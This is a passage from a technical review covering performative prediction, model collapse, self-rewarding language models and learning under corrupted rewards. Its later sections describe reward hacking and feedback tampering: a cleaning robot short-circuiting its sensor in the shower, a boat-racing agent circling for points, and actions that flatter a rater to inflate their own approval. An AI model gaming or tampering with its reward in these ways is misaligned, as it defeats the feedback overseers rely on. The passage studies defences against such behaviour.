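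In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out that people in medicine and education often act on thresholds like this, and they call the weak-influence assumption "patently false in practice". When influence is smooth, stable models exist, but finding one may be impractical if the influence is strong. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that the problem is then PPAD-hard, so an efficient general method for it would also solve a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

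Their alternative is to choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss than the mixture on the pooled data the mixture produced. For a convex loss, such mixtures exist no matter how the data depend on the model. The clinic could predict 0.5 half the time and 0.499 the other half. Half its patients would fall ill, and the best single prediction for the pooled data would be 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. The mixture's error is almost the same, so it counts as stable, even though who gets treatment depends on a random choice between two nearly identical predictions.

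The test for a stable mixture is ordinary regret in another form, so Farina and Perdomo's first method runs any algorithm with low ordinary regret and then draws at random from the models it deployed. Like low ordinary regret, stability does not rule out that another model would have done far better if the developer had used it from the start.

Their newer algorithm reduces the number of deployments, which are often more expensive than data. It needs about d log(1/e) deployments for d parameters and an error of e, ignoring constants and smaller factors. For ten parameters and an error of 0.001, this is about 69, while a method whose regret grows like √T would need about a million. They also prove that if εL/m is at most 1, the average of the models in a slightly stricter kind of mixture is itself stable. This covers the borderline case in which outcomes equal 1 + θ, provided predictions have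 an upper limit. For example, if the limit is 10, the stable prediction is 10.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that convergence is also easier when the model can't influence some of the data. It replaces the condition ε < m/L with ε < m/((1 − s)L), where s is the smallest share of uninfluenced data in any round. If half the data are always uninfluenced, ε can be up to twice as large. However, if the uninfluenced data change for other reasons, the stable model changes with them.

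### Retraining towards a stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when each outcome has a part that the model can't influence, however small. His example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which increases the time people spend on them. Suppose the average watch time for a video x is

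a·f*(x) + b·(deployed prediction for x).

Here f* is the stable signal, such as the video's quality, a is its strength, and b is the strength of the model's influence. The platform retrains by minimising the squared error plus δ times the squared prediction.

The best new prediction for each video is the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, so

new prediction = (a·f* + b·old prediction)/(1 + δ).

If the prediction is already a·f*/(1 + δ − b), this formula returns the same value. Subtracting that value from both sides shows that each round multiplies the difference between the prediction and the fixed value by b/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from every starting point when |b| is below 1 + δ, and otherwise converges only if it starts at the fixed value. The table uses a video with f* = 1, a first prediction of 0, and a = 1 throughout.

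| Round | b = 0.5, δ = 0 | b = 1.5, δ = 0 | b = 1.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 13.19 | 1.53 |
| Limit | 2 | none | 2 |

In the second column, the model's influence is stronger than the signal and the predictions grow without limit. A penalty of 1 makes them converge, with the error shrinking by a quarter per round. Without the penalty, the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues wouldn't cover this influence. The penalty adds curvature to the loss, so retraining can converge with a larger b.

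The limit is a multiple of f*, so it preserves the order of the videos but may not predict watch times accurately. If two videos have f* values of 3 and 1, both convergent columns give predictions of 6 and 2. With b = 0.5 and no penalty, the actual watch times are also 6 and 2. With b = 1.5 and δ = 1, they are 12 and 4, because the penalty makes every prediction too low by a factor of 1 + δ.

Strong influence gives another reason not to treat stability as the goal. When b = 1.5 and there is no penalty, the only stable model predicts −2f*, which is −6 for the better video and −2 for the worse one. These predictions match the outcomes the formula gives, but they rank the worse video above the better one.

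Hardt's result holds however much the model changes which videos people see, as long as no kind of video disappears. The model fits each video separately, so a video's share of the data doesn't affect the best prediction for it. If a less flexible model couldn't represent the correct averages, it would have to trade errors on some videos against errors on others, and the mix of videos would then matter.

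### Measuring the influence

Two rounds of retraining are enough to find b, because each change in the prediction is b/(1 + δ) times the change before it. In the last column of the table, the prediction rises by 0.5 in the first round and by 0.375 in the second. The ratio is 0.75, and multiplying it by 1 + δ = 2 gives b = 1.5. The update formula then gives a·f* = 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 0 = 1. The same calculation works for the middle column, so the platform can find both values before retraining converges, or even if it never does.

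These figures assume exact averages. If sampling error changed the second prediction from 0.875 to 0.925, the estimate of b would be 1.7 instead of 1.5. The platform could reduce such errors by averaging over many videos, if b is the same for all of them.

When only the order of the predictions matters, the platform can instead rescale them to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the predictions then converge to the direction of f* for any positive b, unless the model starts in exactly the opposite direction. The platform therefore doesn't need to know b or choose a penalty. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and f* by at most b/(a + b). For a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, an initial angle of 90 degrees falls to about 11 degrees or less after 22 rounds.

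### When the signal is missing or the influence is uneven

If there is no stable signal (a = 0), retraining with a large enough penalty takes every prediction to zero. With no penalty, a = 0 and b = 1, each outcome equals the prediction, so every model is stable and retraining keeps the initial model. If a is positive instead, each round adds a·f* to the last prediction, so the predictions never settle.

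Uneven influence can change the ranking. Suppose video A has a stable signal of 3 and an influence of 0.2, while video B has a signal of 2 and an influence of 0.8, perhaps because people watch it only when the platform promotes it. Without a penalty, the predictions converge to 3/0.8 = 3.75 for A and 2/0.2 = 10 for B, so B ranks first despite its weaker signal. A penalty of 1 makes the predictions equal, and any higher penalty puts A first. Hardt concludes that if clicks depend 90 per cent on ranking and 10 per cent on quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. That holds only if influence is about equally strong for every item, or if the penalty is large enough to outweigh the differences.

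If the influence changes over time but |b| stays below a fixed limit smaller than 1 + δ, the effect of the starting point still fades with retraining. Retraining converges if the signal and the influence both settle. But two rounds are no longer enough to determine b, because the platform can't distinguish a change in the influence from the effect of the influence itself.

Some influence doesn't fit the formula. In the clinic, a penalty above 1 would stop the alternation, but only by keeping the predicted risk below one half, so nobody would get treatment and everyone would fall ill.

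Even when all of Hardt's conditions hold, f* is only the part of the outcome that the model can't affect. If people watch videos with sensational titles regardless of their position on the page, retraining will settle on sensational titles. Retraining reaches the designers' target only if the outcome the platform records has a part that the model can't affect and that matches this target.

### Models trained on their own output

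The web now includes text written by language models, so a new model may train partly on its predecessors' output. Hardt applies the same reasoning to this case. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If a share s of the training text is real and the rest comes from the latest model, each round multiplies the gap between the model's probabilities and those of the real text by 1 − s. With 10 per cent real text, the gap halves in about seven rounds.

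The share of real data can even shrink towards zero, as long as the shares add up to infinity over time. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its original size. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on fall too fast, and the gap never shrinks below half its original size.

Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data, so a model trained only on its own output doesn't change. With limited samples the model degenerates, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose each model is a bell curve fitted to 100 random draws from the previous one. The standard estimate of the variance is on average 1 per cent too low, so the expected variance falls by 1 per cent a round. After 500 rounds, the expected variance is less than 1 per cent of the original. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when training uses only generated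 data.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied fitting a normal distribution to finite samples when the developer keeps all the old data and can't tell which points are real. For each new batch, they multiply the fraction of the batch that is real by the batch's share of the whole pool. The fitted mean and variance converge to the true ones if and only if these products add up to infinity. With batches of equal size, any fixed nonzero fraction of real data is enough, even 1 per cent. A fraction that falls like 1/√t, where t is the batch number, is not enough, because each new batch is also a smaller share of the pool.

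Keeping old data slows convergence, since the errors of early models stay in the pool. By Hardt's calculation, if 10 per cent of each addition is real, the gap after t rounds shrinks only like t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,024 times as many rounds. Discarding old data closes the gap much faster, but then the sampling error of each batch never averages out, as in Kabra and Patel's example. Turgeman and Tirer find that with a growing pool, the mean converges at the best possible rate when less than half of each batch is generated, and more slowly above that. Their experiments with an image generator fit this pattern. A developer may therefore gain a lot by filtering out generated text, even though the theorem guarantees convergence without it.

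Other papers are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that even 0.1 per cent generated data can halt a model's progress, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* calls recovery from collapse nearly impossible. The first result may not contradict Turgeman and Tirer, because their generated data improve along with the model. If the 0.1 per cent came from an old model that nobody updated, its errors would remain however much data the developer added. The claim about recovery is harder to reconcile with Turgeman and Tirer's theorem and Hardt's, in which a steady supply of real data corrects any starting model. But those theorems concern bell curves and models that fit their data perfectly, and real language models are neither.

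### Models that score their own answers

A self-rewarding language model produces answers, scores them itself, and trains on the scores, so it may receive no outside feedback. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical guarantee for a simple version. In each round, the model writes two answers to each of n prompts. An answer's score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely.

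With unlimited data, each round raises every answer's probability to a fixed power above 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the power is 2, and the model gives one answer a probability of 60 per cent and the only alternative 40 per cent. The first answer rises to 69 per cent after one round, 84 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three, whether it is right or wrong.

The main theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability below a chosen level, such as 95 per cent. The bound shrinks like 1/√n. The theorem doesn't compare the favourite answer with any outside standard. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference", yet they describe the result as a guarantee of alignment. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every prompt with complete confidence would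 satisfy the theorem.

They also conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model. After T rounds, the bound is proportional to

1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2).

Here κ₀ measures how unsure the first model is: it is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of that model's most likely answer. Since c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence, including the first, gives to its most likely answer on any prompt, κ₀ is at most 1/c. The second term is therefore never larger than the first. It vanishes as T grows, but any number of further rounds can at most halve the total.

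For example, if the first model spreads its probability almost evenly over 10,000 answers to every prompt, κ₀ is about 10,000 and c is at most about 1/10,000. If c is at that maximum, the expression is about 200 after one round and never falls below 100. Repeated training may help more than this bound shows, but the theorem doesn't prove that it removes the effect of a poor first model.

Self-rewarding can still make a model more accurate. Suppose every question has two possible answers, the model gives its favourite 60 per cent of the time, and the favourite is right on 80 per cent of questions. The model answers 56 per cent of questions correctly at first, and 80 per cent once training makes it always give its favourite. If the favourite were right on only 30 per cent of questions, the same training would reduce its accuracy from 46 per cent to 30. With unlimited data the favourites never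 change, so the final accuracy depends on how often they were right before training, and nobody can tell the two cases apart from the model's own scores.

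## Can the true reward be learned when the learner's actions corrupt the reward it observes?

A learner's own actions can take it to a place where the observed reward is false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house-cleaning robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. It also describes a real program that, while learning a boat-racing game, circled a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly and lost every race.

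Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, adds one component to the standard model of reinforcement learning. Each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers want, and a corruption function fₛ, which turns the true reward into the reward the learner observes, fₛ(r(s)). In an uncorrupted state, the two rewards are equal. In the shower, the function returns 1 regardless of the true reward. The learner knows neither r nor f. Its regret is the true reward the best policy would have collected minus the true reward the learner collected, so observing a falsely high reward does not lower its regret.

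The observed reward in this model depends only on the state, so Watkins and Dayan's theorem still applies. Q-learning therefore converges to the best policy for the observed reward, which for the robot is to stand in the shower.

### Why corruption is harder to handle than noise

If a sensor's readings are randomly 0.3 too high or too low, the average of 10,000 readings is typically within about 0.003 of the truth. In the shower, the sensor always reads 1 but the true reward is 0, so the average is off by 1 even after 10,000 readings.

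The learner's behavior also determines how often it encounters the error. If the shower is one of 100 places in the house and the robot wanders at random, about 1 per cent of its readings are false. Once it starts seeking high readings, it goes to the shower and stays there, so nearly all its readings are false.

Everitt and colleagues prove that no learner can overcome reward corruption without some assumption about the corruption. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy, however long the learner trains.

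The proof pairs each world, which has true reward r(s) and corruption function fₛ, with a mirror world where the true reward is 1 − r(s) and the corruption function maps a true reward x to fₛ(1 − x). In the mirror world, the learner observes the reward fₛ(1 − (1 − r(s))) = fₛ(r(s)), the same as in the original world. A policy can depend only on what the learner observes, so it leads to the same states with the same probabilities in both worlds.

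Suppose a policy collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world. The true rewards of the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so the policy collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original world. The highest possible total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the policy's regret is

- M − G in the original world
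- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world.

These add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world, so choosing the world where this difference is largest proves the theorem.

For example, suppose the robot always observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In one world, both observations are true. In the other, the sensor reverses both rewards, so the true reward is 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. A robot that spends 90 per cent of its time in the shower has a regret of 0.1 per step in the first world and 0.9 in the second. If it divides its time equally between the two rooms, its regret is 0.5 per step in both worlds, and no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

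With more states, the problem is worse than the theorem states. If the robot can move freely between ten places and any corruption is possible, the rewards it observes could occur even if only the place it visits least has any value. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 0.9 per step, the same as if it visited all ten places equally often.

### One checked result

A little outside information can distinguish a changed reward from a corrupted report if the corruption follows a simple pattern. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, describes a game with two options, one of which pays a point. After four rounds, the reported payouts reverse. Either the payouts have swapped or the reporter has started to lie, and both explanations fit every later report. Under the rules, a reporter who starts lying never stops, so one independently checked result from a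 later round shows which explanation is correct.

Khah gave language models this game with one checked result. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, identified every lying reporter, but it also called the reporter a liar in 38 per cent of cases where the reporter was honest and nothing had changed. It got all of those cases right when the prompt stated the answer, so the errors did not come from failing to read the text. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the test is a poor guide to what they could work out with more time. The result still shows that a learner may answer wrongly even when it has, in principle, enough information.

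### Assumptions that limit the corruption

Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states. Some states may be safe, meaning that the designers have made sure their rewards are correct. At most q of the remaining risky states are corrupt, and the learner doesn't know which ones. They also considered assuming that observed and true rewards differ only slightly, but their examples violate this because the shower turns a reward of 0 into 1.

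They add three assumptions that make the environment easy:

- The learner can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of ½ or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on for every level.

Even so, a learner that allows for corruption can do almost as badly as possible. The paper considers a Bayesian learner, which gives every possible world a probability, updates these as it observes rewards, and maximises the expected true reward. Suppose there are six risky states with observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and the learner is told that at most two are corrupt. If it gives corruption a low probability, it goes to the sixth state and stays there. But the same observations fit a world in which the sixth state has a true reward of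 1/6 and the first has a true reward of 1, and there the learner loses 5/6 per step forever. With n risky states, the loss per step is 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 for 100 states.

More exploration doesn't help, because each state gives the same reading on every visit. Changing the learner's initial beliefs doesn't help much either. If they lead the learner to prefer the fourth state, there is a world in which that state is worth 1/6 and the first is worth 1. The theorem covers almost any set of initial beliefs, since nearly all of them lead the learner to prefer a single state. Safe states prevent the failure only if the learner can find out about other states' rewards there, which is the idea behind decoupled feedback.

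This result concerns regret in the worst-case world. If the learner's initial probabilities match how often each kind of world occurs, no other policy has a lower average regret. But its designers would need good reasons for those probabilities, because the learner can't correct them from its observations.

### Choosing at random among good states

The Bayesian learner fails because it commits to one state, which may be corrupt. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, avoids this by choosing at random among options that look good enough. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyze, the learner visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least h, picks one at random, and stays there.

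Suppose nₕ states meet the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, and these may be worth nothing. The others are worth at least h, so the expected true reward per step is at least

h(1 − q/nₕ).

Raising the threshold increases h, but it also leaves fewer states on the list, so a corrupt one is more likely to be chosen. If there are n states and high rewards are as common as the assumption requires, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/n), and the guaranteed reward is (1 − √(q/n))². The table gives the results for different shares of corrupt states.

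| Corrupt states | Best threshold | Guaranteed true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With 1,000 states and one corrupt, quantilisation's regret is at most about 0.06 per step, while the Bayesian learner's can be close to 1. The guarantee weakens quickly as the share of corrupt states grows. If high rewards are as common as the assumption requires, picking at random from all states gives an average true reward of at least ½, and quantilisation guarantees less than this once more than about 9 per cent of states are corrupt. The guarantee is this low partly because the bound counts each sound state on the list as worth only h, when most are worth more, so quantilisation may still do better than random choice in practice.

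Randomising in this way helps only when the state with the highest observed reward is more likely to be corrupt than other states with high observed reward. That would not be the case if corrupt states were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues argue that it is the realistic case, because in their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones that a reward-seeking learner prefers.

Other kinds of randomness don't give the same protection. Many learners use an ε-greedy rule, which usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. Suppose one action leads to a sound state with a reward of 0.98, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. An ε-greedy learner enters the corrupt state whenever it takes the action that looks best, and 99 per cent of the time when it acts randomly. A quantiliser chooses randomly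 between the two states rather than among the 100 actions, so it has an even chance of picking the sound one.

### Quantilisation in practice

Everitt and colleagues tested these methods on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and the remaining tiles were worth 0.1. In a million steps, Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, and its true reward averaged 0.03 or less per step. With four goals, quantilisers with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 averaged a true reward of between 0.67 and 0.77 per step. This is close to the 0.72 expected from choosing at random among the four goals and the corrupt tile.

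With only one goal, the results were worse than the theory predicts. The same two tiles meet all three thresholds, so each quantiliser should average about 0.45. The measured averages were 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 as the threshold rose. At the highest threshold, the quantiliser could have spent at most about 5 per cent of its time on the goal, so it wasn't choosing evenly between the two tiles as the theorem assumes. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

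The threshold is also hard to set by trial and error. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on the theory of agents, warns that raising it will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the method fails, perhaps suddenly. Suppose 1,000 sound states have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 0.999, and one corrupt state has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. As the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.99, 0.999 and 1, the average observed reward rises from 0.95 to 1, so a designer who could see only the observed reward would keep raising the threshold. Meanwhile, the average true reward falls from 0.94 to 0.90, 0.50 and then 0.

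In most real tasks, a learner can't collect a high reward by staying in one state. For these tasks, the paper has a general version of the method that chooses among policies that get their rewards from different states. Its guarantee can be very weak when the learner spends most of its time travelling between rewards. The authors call it unsuitable for practical use because it must first estimate the value of every fixed policy. They speculate that it would suit the boat race. Circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so the threshold could be low enough to admit many winning policies.

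A more recent approach keeps the learner close to a reference policy that people already trust. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method for cases where the observed reward is correlated with the true reward while the learner follows that policy. It maximises the observed reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy, which gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty is necessary because the correlation provides little information about states the reference policy rarely visits. If a robot following that policy almost never entered the shower, the false readings there would barely affect the correlation.

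All these results assume a fixed corruption function. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the learner's actions can change it. We could try including such changes in the state, as with the rater's frame of mind in Q-learning. If a robot that moves among 100 places can break its sensor, each place becomes two states, one with the sensor working and one with it broken. Half of the 200 states are then corrupt, and the quantilisation guarantee falls to about 0.09. If the robot can't repair the sensor, breaking it is a trap, and the theorem no longer applies.

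### Learning with a limited amount of corruption

A separate line of research assumes a limit on the total amount of corruption over time, usually written C, rather than on the number of corrupt states. An adversary may falsify rewards, and in many versions also the next state, until the total reaches C. Regret is again measured in true reward.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP*, assume that the learner knows C, the number of corrupted steps. Their algorithm adds a bonus to its estimate for each action in each state, so that false reports don't make it abandon an action. After n tries, this bonus includes a term of 2C/(n − C), capped at 1. If C = 50, the term stays at 1 until the learner has tried the action 150 times, and it falls to 0.1 after 1,050 tries, when at most 50 of the observations can be false.

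With S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret is at most of order

√(SAT) + S²A + CSA.

Corruption adds a fixed amount of regret for each corrupted step, and some such increase is provably unavoidable. Suppose nine actions give a reward of ½ and a tenth gives 1, but an adversary reports ½ for the first C times the learner tries the tenth. To be sure of finding the best action, the learner must try every action more than C times, which loses about ½ × 9C on the other nine. If it stops trying an action sooner, that action may be the best one, and the learner then loses ½ in every later round.

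When the learner doesn't know C, the timing of the adversary's choice matters. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the adversary chooses each round's corruption on the basis of earlier rounds only. Their method runs several algorithms side by side, each designed for a different total amount of corruption. Leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the problem, its regret is at most

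min(1/Δ, √T) + C,

where Δ is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the second best. This is the best worst-case rate for problems with a finite table of states and actions, and Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, still cite √T + C as the matching upper and lower bound.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) gave an earlier bound of order C√T + C², which is much larger than √T + C. For a million episodes and C = 100, the older bound comes to 110,000 and the newer one to 1,100. For C = 1,000, the older bound exceeds a million, which is more than the learner could lose, while the newer one is 2,000.

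If the adversary sees each action before deciding whether to falsify the result, not knowing the total corruption C hurts the learner much more. Wu and colleagues prove that if a learner has a bound of the form √T + TᵃCᵇ for every C, then a + b/2 must be at least 1. The second term is therefore at least T when C = √T, so in a million episodes, 1,000 corrupted steps are enough to make any guarantee of this form useless. A designer can instead choose a level of corruption to tolerate, as in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024), but tolerating more makes the learner perform worse, and the guarantee no longer holds if the actual corruption exceeds the chosen level.

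The best current bound for linear bandits, where an action's reward is a weighted sum of its d features, also assumes a known corruption budget C. Standard methods divide each observed reward by the probability of the action, so one false report about an action with a 1 per cent probability counts as 100. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) replaces this estimate with a less sensitive one and obtains regret of order d√T + dC over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the adversary sees the action before corrupting the reward. With ten features and a million rounds, this is 10,000 + 10C, so the bound gives no useful guarantee once about a tenth of the rounds are fully corrupted.

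### When the learner triggers the corruption

These bounds are useful when C is small compared with T. An outside attacker may have limited resources, but a faulty sensor gives a false reading every time the robot enters the shower, so C grows with each visit.

Wei and colleagues measure the corruption in each episode by its largest effect on any state and action, whether or not the learner encounters them. If the sensor in one state always reports the maximum reward when the true reward is 0, the corruption is 1 in every episode. After T episodes, C = T and the bound is √T + T, but the learner can't lose more than T in total. One permanently corrupt state therefore makes the bound vacuous, even if the learner never enters it. Schlisselberg and colleagues also criticize these bounds for growing linearly with the number of episodes when there is a large deviation at a single state.

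Wu and colleagues count only the steps at which corruption occurs, so a robot that stayed out of the shower would have a low C. But C then depends on the robot's own behaviour, and their algorithm must be given C in advance. If the robot enters the shower once per episode, C is at least T and the bound is again vacuous. The bonus for uncertainty doesn't help, because all the observations in the shower are false and further visits never produce true ones to outnumber them. To guarantee a low C, the designers would need a way to keep the robot out of corrupt states, which is what they wanted the algorithm to do.

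A better proof could not remove this limit. In the shower and kitchen example, C is 0 in the world where the readings are true and T in the mirror world, and no policy can have regret below T/2 in both worlds.

Some regret bounds do not grow with reward corruption because they define regret by the losses as they occur, rather than by the true reward. In *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, Jin (2023) obtains regret of order √T plus the corruption of the transitions alone, however an adversary chooses the losses. Schlisselberg and colleagues allow arbitrary transitions at a few fixed steps of each episode without adding regret that grows with the size of the change. By the measure both papers use, a robot that stands in the shower collecting the maximum reading has no regret.

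The budget approach can still help if the learner's influence is constant but small. If its actions can inflate the reward by at most 0.001 per episode, C is at most 1,000 over a million episodes. With ten states and five actions, multiplying C by SA gives 50,000, or a loss of 5 per cent before logarithms and other constants. At 0.02 per episode, the same calculation gives a million, or a loss of 100 per cent, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

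## Does it help to take feedback on actions the learner did not perform?

When the house-cleaning robot stands in the shower, it observes only the shower's reward, through a sensor that fails there, so it has no other reading to check that one against. If the robot could ask about the shower from the kitchen, the fault would not affect the answer. Such feedback is called decoupled because it concerns an action or state chosen independently of what the learner is doing when the feedback arrives.

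Everitt and colleagues extended their model of corrupted reward to include such reports. In each state, the learner receives a report about the reward of a randomly chosen state, or a blank if the current state provides no information about the chosen one. A state is now corrupt if the reports received there may be false, whichever state they concern. As before, at most q states are corrupt, and reports received in safe states are always true.

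Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. In each state, the learner receives reports on both, and these always give the first state a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. If either report were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so the learner can trust the reports. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives a report on a state only while it is in that state. After observing 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, it can rule out only the case where both reports are false.

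In general, the learner can find each state's true reward if it can get reports about that state from at least one safe state, or from more than 2q states. At most q states can give false reports, so the true reports are always in the majority when more than 2q states report. With two corrupt states, the robot needs reports about the shower from five different places, because four could split two against two. Repeated reports from the same place don't count, since a faulty sensor can repeat the same error.

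The expected learning time is finite, but the paper's upper bound on it is very loose. For ten states, two actions and a longest trip of five steps, the bound is about 20 million steps, because the learner in the proof moves at random. When such reports are available, the Bayesian learner that failed without them has regret per step that falls to zero over time.

Everitt and colleagues argue that careful human evaluations in a secure laboratory could meet the condition, as could stories, which can describe any situation and are widely available. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable because each action gives information only about states that are easy to reach. In one of their examples, the learner misperceives the supervisor in the only state where it could learn which of two states is better, so it settles in the worse one.

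The theorem concerns feedback errors that depend on where the learner is. If the person answering gives the same false report about the shower wherever the robot asks, the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards applies again.

### Asking about one action while performing another

Reports about random states may have little to do with the learner's current task. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed a method that uses feedback about the learner's current state, but on an action chosen separately from the one the learner performs. The feedback is approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action is, including its later consequences. Because the score already covers the future, the learner can be myopic, meaning it chooses the action with the highest expected approval now and ignores later scores.

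A learner could propose each action and wait for a score before acting. The action could not then tamper with its own score, but the learner would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval gives similar protection without the delay. Its simplest version repeats these steps:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Draw an action a from the current policy, and separately draw a second action k, called the query, from the same policy.
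3. Perform a, which leads to a new state.
4. Receive the supervisor's approval of k. If a tampered with the feedback, this reading may be false.
5. Adjust the policy to make k more likely, in proportion to the reading. (A negative reading makes k less likely.)

The last step is a policy gradient update, a standard way to train a policy by changing its parameters directly. If k always equaled a, the procedure would be ordinary policy gradient learning from approval. When k and a are drawn separately, a tampering action can inflate the reading, but the update credits whichever action the learner asked about.

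### Why tampering does not raise its own score

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the reading whatever the query. Let v(k) be the true approval of k, and let c be the amount added, which depends on the state that a leads to. The reading is then v(k) + c. Let p(k) be the probability that the policy chooses k, and ∇p(k) its gradient, the direction in the space of parameters that increases p(k) fastest. Each update is a small step size times the reading times ∇p(k)/p(k). Leaving out the step size, its expected value is

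E[(v(k) + c)∇p(k)/p(k)] = E[v(k)∇p(k)/p(k)] + E[c] · E[∇p(k)/p(k)].

The last term is a product of two averages because c depends on a, and a and k are separate draws. Its second factor is

Σ p(k) · ∇p(k)/p(k) = Σ ∇p(k) = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to 1 and so their changes must cancel. The remaining term is exactly the expected update without tampering.

For example, suppose the learner can either work, which has a true approval of 1, or tamper, which has a true approval of 0. Tampering adds 5 to any reading.

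| Action performed | Reading for a query about working | Reading for a query about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 6 | 5 |

An ordinary learner gets feedback only on the action it performs. It receives 1 for working and 5 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled learner that tampers half the time receives an average of 3.5 for queries about working and 2.5 for queries about tampering. If it tampers 90 per cent of the time, the averages are 5.5 and 4.5. Working always averages 1 more, so training makes tampering less likely. But tampering still adds noise, and the learner may need many more rounds to detect the difference.

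With a sensor like the one in the shower, tampering replaces the true reading instead of adding to it. Suppose every reading is 5 after tampering. If the learner tampers with probability p, the expected reading for working is higher by only 1 − p, because rounds with tampering provide no information. The expected update still points in the right direction as long as p is below 1, but it is a tenth of its normal size when p is 0.9. If the learner always tampers, the expected update is zero.

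### When tampering raises only its own score

Flattery might put a rater in a good mood and raise every score by the same amount. It might also persuade the rater that flattery is good, which would raise only the scores for flattery. Uesato and colleagues call actions with the second effect self-aggrandizing, and their theorem does not cover them.

Suppose tampering now adds 5 only to queries about tampering. Queries about working always get 1. Queries about tampering get 5 if the learner has just tampered and 0 otherwise, so they average 5p, where p is the fraction of the time the learner tampers. Training therefore favours tampering when p is greater than 1/5.

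A learner that tampers 10 per cent of the time gets an average of 0.5 for queries about tampering, and training makes tampering rarer still. A learner that starts by choosing evenly between the two actions gets 2.5, and training makes it tamper more. If tampering added 50 instead of 5, the threshold above which training favours tampering would be 2 per cent. Decoupling still helps, since an ordinary learner would favour tampering however rarely it tried it, but the result now depends on how often the learner tampers at the start of training. Uesato and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that a guarantee might hold when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at every step.

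### Why Q-learning needs a correction

The method also has a Q-learning version, which keeps a table of estimated approval. The learner separately draws an action to take and an action to query, each by an ε-greedy rule, and then updates the estimate for the queried action.

It is not enough in this version to draw the performed action and the queried action separately. The policy changes during training, and when it favours tampering, the learner is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering. Queries about tampering therefore occur mostly when the readings are inflated, even though the two draws are independent in every round.

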